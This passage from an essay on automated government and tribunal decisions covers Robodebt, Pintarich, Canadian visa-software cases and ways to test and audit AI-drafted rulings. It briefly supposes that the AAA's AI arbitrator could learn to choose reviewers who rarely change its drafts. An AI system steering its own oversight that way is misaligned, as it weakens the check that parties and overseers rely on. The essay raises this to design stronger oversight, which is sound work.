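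With so few appeals, the quality of the tribunal's work has little effect on the total number of wrong decisions. Suppose a computer makes *N* decisions and a share *e* of them are wrong. If a share *a* of the people wronged appeal, and the tribunal corrects a share *c* of those cases, the number of wrong decisions left is:

N × e × (1 − a × c)

Suppose software issues 100,000 debts, 60% of them are wrong, and 1% of the people wronged appeal. A tribunal that corrects 80% of the appealed debts leaves 59,520 wrong debts in place, and a perfect tribunal leaves 59,400. Perfect judging would help 120 more people, while correcting the rule in the software would help all 60,000.

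A tribunal reviewing an individual appeal can discover a systematic error but cannot remedy it unless somebody applies the ruling to the people who did not appeal. The agency could find those people by searching its records for every debt the faulty rule produced.

The agency does not have to agree with every ruling. Tribunal members can be wrong, and 114 rulings did accept averaging. But an agency that disagrees should take the question to a court, as the judge in *Prygodicz* pointed out, rather than repeat the disputed calculation.

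The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's replacement publish first-tier social security decisions with wider implications. The new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 with additional powers to refer and escalate significant cases. But that same month, the Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate some older debts using its own interpretation of the law, which a tribunal ruling had cast doubt on two months earlier. The dispute concerned a different way of allocating earnings to benefit periods, but the department was again relying on an interpretation that the tribunal had questioned.

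### A letter that was not a decision

Most Robodebt notices were issued without an official exercising judgment. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, an official did consider the case, but the computer produced a letter he had not intended.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1,157,000, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. After speaking to him, a tax officer typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, described as including interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the request about interest was pending, and he did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax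 office cancelled only part of the interest.

The letter appeared to waive about $318,000. All three appeal judges agreed that, read naturally, it meant the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The tax office had therefore not yet made a decision and could still make one. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

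The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that they would be. He pointed out that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with people involved only at the review stage, and said the legal idea of a decision had to take account of this. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs the typed version without checking it. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter because its official privately had something else in mind.

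Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive official letters, because they cannot know what an official was thinking. The bank in this case had also relied on the letter. The majority's approach protects the public from losing money through a template error, but it places the risk on the person with the least chance of spotting the mistake. The majority's approach remains the law because Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

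Someone who receives a favorable computer-generated letter should therefore ask an official to confirm that they have considered and decided the specific request. Pintarich also tried to argue that the tax office was bound by contract, or by the rule that can hold a person to a promise someone else has relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because he raised them too late, so it did not decide whether they were valid.

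When a computer refuses someone a benefit, that person faces the opposite problem. If no official thought about the claim, the agency might argue that there is no decision to appeal. *Pintarich* does not require a tribunal to accept that argument. The majority accepted that its definition of a decision may not suit every issue, and distinguished earlier cases about whether a tribunal or other review body could hear an appeal. A tribunal could reasonably treat the refusal as a decision, since otherwise the most fully automated systems would be the hardest to challenge.

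### Statutes that let a computer decide

Parliament can avoid this argument by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does. A paper from the Attorney-General's Department consultation *Use of automated decision-making by government* identifies 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions. Some provisions only authorise the decisions, while others add safeguards.

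These laws usually name the official who is responsible for the computer's decisions, and some let an official replace a wrong decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that commission legislation, says that provisions on automated decisions should include transparency and safeguards, and that departments should consider whether a person can appeal the replacement decision. For example, a computer might demand $2,600 and an official might reduce the debt to $1,500 while the appeal is pending. Without a clear rule, the parties could then dispute which decision the tribunal is reviewing.

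Such a law settles who made the decision, but not whether the decision is correct. It would not have made Robodebt lawful, because the scheme's calculation conflicted with the law on how much people were entitled to receive.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

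Three years later, Australia still has no such framework. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which she presents as a way to prevent another Robodebt (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). It would require transparency, human oversight and review rights, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney has also warned that new tools in aged care and disability services leave staff little capacity to override the results (Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026)).

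A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies how they use automated decision-making, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. A welfare recipient could learn from a privacy policy that software was probably involved, but not how the software calculated $2,600.

### "An officer decided"

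Canadian immigration applicants have tried to find out what software did in cases where an officer made the final decision. Most of these disputes concern Chinook, the spreadsheet tool from the Quebec arbitration case. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department says the tool neither uses AI for decision-making nor recommends results.

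The leading case is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which an officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused a work permit for entrepreneurs and self-employed people (Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions*). The applicant argued that AI had produced the decision. Justice Brown of the Federal Court wrote that it "was made by a Visa Officer and not by software" (quoted by BC Injury Law). He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is hard to reconcile with the department's description of Chinook. But he considered the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to assess whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

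Later rulings followed the same approach. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes one in which an applicant suspected that Chinook was involved because she and her family had received largely identical decisions. The court attributed the similarity to the family's reliance on the same documents. It dismissed her concerns as speculation because there was no "clear evidence" that the software had replaced the officer or led to an unfair decision.

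Clear evidence is hard to get. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), the government had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets or included them in the record for the court. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left open whether the record was deficient, according to *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, a review by the immigration lawyers' association CILA. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the court considered how much applicants are entitled to know about such software. Paul Daly summarizes the answer as "not much at all" in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Administrative Law Matters).

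The courts have good reasons for caution. Officials use software for almost everything, so if suspicion alone justified an investigation of the officer's computer, every refused applicant could demand one. "An officer decided" is also a proper answer to the claim that the officer delegated the decision to a machine.

The fact that a person made the decision does not answer the claim that the software affected what the officer knew. Suppose an applicant submits a signed lease for her new restaurant, but the spreadsheet on the officer's screen shows only her savings and travel history, and the officer refuses the permit because her business plan is vague. The officer may have decided without seeing the best evidence against refusal. The officer could have opened the full file, but without the spreadsheet or a record of which documents were opened, neither the applicant nor the court can tell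 whether the officer saw the lease.

In both countries, the agency holds the evidence about what its official did. The Australian tax office called its officer to testify that he had not made the decision in the letter, which helped it win. Canadian applicants had no comparable access to the visa officers' work. A court that requires clear evidence should at least expect the government to keep records that could provide it.

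### What a reviewing member needs from the agency

A tribunal that conducts merits review is in a better position than these courts because it can decide the case afresh, but it still depends heavily on the agency's file. The Ombudsman's 2024 investigation of four Australian agencies found that in many cases the agency sends documents and does not appear at the hearing, so the member has nobody to ask about the software.

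The file should contain the input data, including the source of each figure and the period it covers. In the example, the error would be fairly obvious to a member who saw the entry "$13,000, whole year" beside 13 fortnightly reports of no income, but not to one who saw only the total debt. Robodebt's software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. To catch such errors, the member needs the original records as well as the software's version of them. A tribunal's own AI summary would not help if it drew only on the agency's notice, since it would probably repeat the $2,600 as fact.

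The member also needs the rule or model that the agency applied. Robodebt's basic rule was to divide the employer's figure by the number of fortnights, which a member can compare with the statute. A machine-learning model can't be stated that briefly, so the agency should identify the version it used, the model's inputs and any score at which the outcome changes. It should also be able to run the case again with corrected data. If the result stays the same after the agency removes a duplicated wage, the mistake may not have mattered. For a language model, the agency should keep the instructions, the documents supplied and the original output, because running it again may produce different text.

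Agencies sometimes object that disclosure would help people cheat. That risk can justify keeping a fraud detection threshold out of public documents, but not hiding how the agency calculated a debt. The person said to owe the money must be able to respond to the calculation, so showing it only to the tribunal member is not enough.

Error rates in similar cases are the hardest information to obtain, and agencies' existing figures can mislead. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 debt notices, 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. The agency can truthfully report that the tribunal overturned only 1% of its notices, and a welfare group can report that half of all appeals succeeded. Neither figure measures how many notices were wrong, because the people who appealed may not be typical. Staff could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of notices against payslips. If 60 of 200 randomly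 chosen notices were wrong, the error rate would be about 30%, plus or minus roughly six percentage points.

A member should not cancel a debt just because 30% of similar debts are wrong. But the member can use the error rate to decide how closely to examine the debt, and whether it is reasonable to rely on the software's figure when the appellant has no payslips. If members hearing Robodebt appeals had known that most of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts, they would have had a strong reason to ask the department for proof of what the appellant earned each fortnight.

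## How review can be organised and tested

An agency can make a computer's decision easier to review by keeping the right records, and a tribunal can do the same for its own AI drafts. The tribunal can also control when members see a draft, what material comes with it and which cases the tool may handle. Each safeguard catches some errors and misses others, and researchers have tested few of them on anything like a tribunal ruling.

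### Deciding before the draft appears

To reduce anchoring, the software can hide its draft until the member has recorded a provisional outcome. A member who had typed "refuse eviction, furnace unrepaired since January" could hardly overlook the conflict with an AI order evicting the tenant.

The note might take five minutes, or 83 hours per 1,000 cases. Having to read the file first is a larger drawback, because the tool can then save the member only writing time. The doctors in the skin disease experiment worked in this order and became more accurate overall, but no group saw the AI's answers first, so it is unclear how much the order helped.

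A member in a hurry could write "evict" in the note for 40 cases without opening a file. Asking for a sentence on the losing side's best argument would make this harder. Members must also be free to change their minds after writing the note, or it too will anchor their decisions.

### Links to the file and evidence against the draft

Linking each finding to its source helps the member catch invented citations and wrong figures. The member could check the $10,800 in seconds, but the link should open the whole ledger. A cropped image of the balance on 1 June would seem to confirm the figure but omit the payment made three days later.

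The best evidence that links to sources help comes from the Los Angeles default judgment trial, but the skin disease experiment suggests that convincing sources can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Links also take time to follow and can't reveal an omission.

To catch omissions, a separate model should read the whole file and list the evidence against the tool's draft, such as the tenant's photographs and her messages about the cold. If the tool produces the list using the same search that missed the furnace, it will probably miss the furnace again.

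The main drawback of these lists is false alarms. If members spend ten minutes on each list and one list in 20 changes a result, each corrected order takes 200 minutes of review. That would be a good use of their time, but members who find nothing in the first 15 lists may stop reading them. No published study appears to have tested such lists on tribunal files. The nearest evidence is the trial in which doctors did better when they saw ratings of the AI's advice based on three other models.

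### Limits on cases, logs and fresh decisions

A tribunal could confine AI drafting to cases that are uncontested or rest only on documents, so that an AI draft could not distort a member's memory of testimony. But members would then get no help with contested cases, which usually need the longest reasons.

"Uncontested" needs a careful definition. A landlord and tenant who have signed a repayment plan agree on the result, but a tenant who misses the hearing may be ill or may not have understood the notice. The requests that the Los Angeles court wrongly granted show that an unanswered claim can be unsound. When a tenant is absent, there is better evidence for using a tool to check the landlord's paperwork than for using one to draft the order. If the tenant later raises a defence, the case should return to the ordinary process.

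Without a log, nobody else can tell how a member used a draft. A useful log records the model version, the prompts, the documents the member opened, the original draft and the time of signing. Storage is cheap, but members may feel watched and avoid putting doubts in writing. Logs are useful for audits and complaints, but there is no evidence that they alone make rulings more accurate. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) lists log-keeping among the duties that the EU's AI Act will place on organisations using high-risk tools.

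Finally, a losing party could have the right to a fresh decision by a second member who works without AI and has not seen the first draft. This can correct any kind of error. If parties asked for it in 2% of 100,000 rulings and each case took 70 minutes, members would spend about 2,300 hours a year on them, and more if they had to hold new hearings. A landlord owed $1,800 a month would also wait longer for a final decision. The safeguard only helps people who challenge a decision, and few of those affected by Robodebt reached the tribunal.

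### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Parties can also correct the AI's summary before anyone relies on it. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, built this step into its AI arbitrator. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) reports that the tool became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives the limit as $25,000 per claim. The developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

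The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe these steps:

1. The claimant agrees to the process, files the claim online and pays $2,500.
2. The other party has ten business days to agree. If that party refuses, the Association refunds the fee. If the parties' contract requires arbitration with the Association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
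3. Each side submits arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries.
4. The AI chooses a human arbitrator from the Association's roster. A party can object, for example because of bias.
5. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
6. The arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them.
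7. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs.

By choosing this process, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by AI.

Working through the issues one by one gives the arbitrator more chances to correct the AI than reviewing a finished draft would. But the rules do not require the arbitrator to form a view before reading the AI's analysis, and the award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

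The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft award, so a builder who can correct a misdated invoice in the AI's summary cannot object if the analysis treats that invoice as unimportant. After the arbitrator signs the award, the parties may ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors. US courts offer little further protection, because federal law lets them set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough to set aside an award.

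The AI arbitrator's first year has produced little evidence. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. No figures on the number or quality of its awards appear to have come out since.

The American Arbitration Association advertises that cases with its AI arbitrator finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, so they come from testing and not from real disputes. The advertised time saving also conflicts with the Association's projection that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, since a cut of 20% to 25% would leave 45 to 60 days.

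*Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, by McKinsey, which helped build the tool, mentions a goal of increasing the Association's caseload capacity tenfold. Unless the number of arbitrators also grows, each will have much less time to check a draft.

### What would transfer to an eviction tribunal

The party check would transfer best if the tribunal translates the summary and helps tenants who have no lawyer. National Law Review advises lawyers to prepare their clients for this stage and not to treat it as a formality, but most tenants would have nobody to prepare them.

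The consent rule is much harder to transfer to tribunals. As Milo points out, arbitration rests on consent, so informed parties can agree to give AI a larger role. A tenant facing eviction has not chosen the tribunal and cannot take the dispute elsewhere. Her agreement also could not give software a power that the legislature gave to tribunal members.

A tribunal could still let both sides opt in to AI drafting under a member's control, but only if refusing did not disadvantage the tenant. Suppose an ordinary hearing takes nine weeks to arrange and the AI route takes three. Most landlords would accept the AI route at once. A tenant with a freezing flat might also want the faster route, but would have to choose between a quick answer and a more careful one. If the tribunal moved members from ordinary hearings to the AI route, anyone who refused would wait even longer.

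A tribunal should not copy the rule that lets the AI choose its own reviewer. The Association does not explain in its rules how the software makes this choice, and if the software learned to select arbitrators who rarely change its drafts, their review would be a weaker check. Assigning members at random would avoid the problem. The rule that a decision can be reopened only for clerical errors would also be too strict for a case in which someone can lose a home.

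### Testing whether members catch errors

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect over-reliance on AI in a ruling that has no hallucinations. An outsider who has only the ruling usually can't detect it, but a tribunal has the files and can run tests.

In a blind re-decision, a second member decides the same case without seeing the AI draft or the original ruling. If there was a hearing, the second member listens to the recording. Careful members also disagree with each other, so the tribunal needs to measure how often two unaided members reach the same result. If they do so in 85% of cases, but an AI-assisted member and an unaided one agree in only 75%, the tool is probably changing results. A panel can then examine the disagreements to see who was right. At 70 minutes per case, re-deciding 300 cases takes 350 hours.

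A tribunal can measure members' checking directly by planting errors in AI drafts. It removes a payment from some drafts, adds an invented ruling to others and leaves important evidence out of a third group, then counts how many of the errors members catch. It should report each kind separately, since people catch wrong numbers far more often than omissions. Members should know that such tests happen, but not when. The tests should use closed files, or software that stops a faulty order from going out, so that no tenant receives one. With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

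Records of how long members keep files open cost little to collect but are easy to misread. A member who signs an order 90 seconds after opening a 90-page file has not read it, but one who keeps a file open for an hour may have been away from the desk. Comparing times across files of different lengths is more informative. If members typically spend six minutes on a file whether it has 20 pages or 200, they are probably not reading the long ones. If managers set a target for time spent, members will leave files open to meet it.

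A tribunal also has to repeat its tests when the model changes. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by people who run the online dispute service Kleros, describes a test on 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, decided each dispute with the same instructions. They disagreed on 11, and in 10 of those Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer and Opus 4.8 for the company. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

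The company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly, which may or may not have been more correct. A tribunal that installed such an update could become harder on tenants without anyone deciding that it should. Running the same old cases through every new version would reveal such a shift before members saw any of that version's drafts.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

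The override rate is the share of AI drafts whose result members change. It is the easiest figure to collect and one of the least informative. These three invented tribunals all have an override rate of 2%:

| Tribunal | Drafts with the wrong result | Errors that members catch | Override rate | Wrong orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 4% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% | 80 |

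Tribunal A has a good tool and careful members, while Tribunal C has a poor tool and members who miss most of its mistakes, yet managers at both would see members override the tool at the same rate.

A fall in the rate is just as hard to interpret, because the tool may have improved or members may have come to trust it more. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey of arbitration professionals, found that regular users of AI trust it significantly more than other people do, but a survey of trust can't show whether that trust is justified. Regular users may have learned from experience that AI works, or people who already trusted it may have used it more.

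Planted errors make the override rate more useful. If members change a share *r* of results, and tests show that they catch a share *d* of errors, the share of orders that are still wrong is about:

r × (1 − d) / d

For Tribunal C, the estimate is 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 8%. It assumes that members catch real errors as often as planted ones and never make a correct draft wrong. Neither assumption will be exactly true, but the result would still show Tribunal C that it has a serious problem.

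### What a clean audit of 300 rulings shows

Suppose auditors examine 300 randomly chosen AI-assisted rulings and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare errors. If a share *p* of all rulings are seriously wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the clean audit, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

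(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of rulings in the sample. For a tribunal that issues 100,000 rulings a year, roughly the caseload of Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 seriously wrong rulings a year, though the real number may be much lower.

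The auditors would need to check about 3,000 rulings and find no serious errors to bring the limit down to 100 wrong rulings a year. At an hour each, this would take 3,000 hours instead of 300. If they found one serious error in a sample of 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 1,600 rulings.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error in the rulings they examine. If they notice only half, the error rate could still be as high as about 2% after an audit of 300 rulings that finds no errors. Auditors who read only the order, and not the file, would miss the furnace, as the member did.

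The error rate in a small group of cases can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 rulings involve a tenant who complained about serious disrepair. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were sound, the error rate in that group could be as high as 18%, or about 900 rulings. The tribunal should therefore draw extra samples from the cases where an omission would do the most harm. It should also audit rulings that members wrote without AI, since a 1% error rate in AI-assisted rulings might be an improvement.

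### Who should audit

An audit can threaten a member's independence if the people who decide on reappointment also see the member's error rate. A member who expects auditors to favor quick evictions might start to order more of them.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (2026), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies track the quality of decisions and the time adjudicators take to review files. But agencies may not rate the job performance of administrative law judges, who hear disability appeals among other cases, so the Conference recommends individual appraisals only for other adjudicators and support staff. It still encourages agencies to use quality assurance techniques.

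A landlord-tenant tribunal could separate the two similarly. Retired members, members of another tribunal or university researchers could audit the rulings under a confidentiality agreement and publish results for the tribunal as a whole. Each member could see their own results privately. The auditors would check whether each ruling dealt with the evidence and applied the right law, not whether they would have given the tenant another month.

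The ministry should not choose the auditors, especially at tribunals where it is a party, and neither should the tool's supplier. The American Arbitration Association sells the AI arbitrator service, and its own governance committee oversees the output. The committee's checks may be good, but an outside body would have less to lose by reporting bad results.

Complete anonymity would go too far, because somebody has to be able to act if the logs show a member signing 40 orders in an hour. The tribunal could publish in advance what triggers a referral, and send those cases to a conduct body that has no part in reappointments.

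Auditors also need a rule for serious errors they find in real cases. It is better to audit within days of signing than to wait until every deadline for a review or appeal has passed, because by then the tenant may already have lost her home. Auditors should tell both parties about a serious error, so that either can ask the tribunal to review the order. They should not change the order themselves, because that would make them an appeal body that nobody appointed.

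### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can run some checks on published rulings without the tribunal's cooperation. Tribunals Ontario began by publishing Landlord and Tenant Board orders from January to May 2026. It adds current orders every month and plans to go back in stages to 2021, leaving out confidential orders. The American Arbitration Association keeps its awards confidential, so outsiders cannot check even the citations.

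A researcher could check the Board's orders for citations to rulings that do not exist, arithmetic errors and paragraphs that recur in unrelated cases. They could also compare how often members refuse or postpone an eviction. If Ontario ever lifted its ban on AI for adjudicators, researchers could compare new orders with the older ones. A sudden fall in postponements after members began using a tool would be worth investigating, though a change in the law or the economy could also cause one.

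Outside auditors cannot detect omissions such as the furnace from published orders alone, because the case files are not public. To test for such omissions, the tribunal would have to give the auditors access to a random sample of complete files, with safeguards for the medical records, bank statements and addresses in them.
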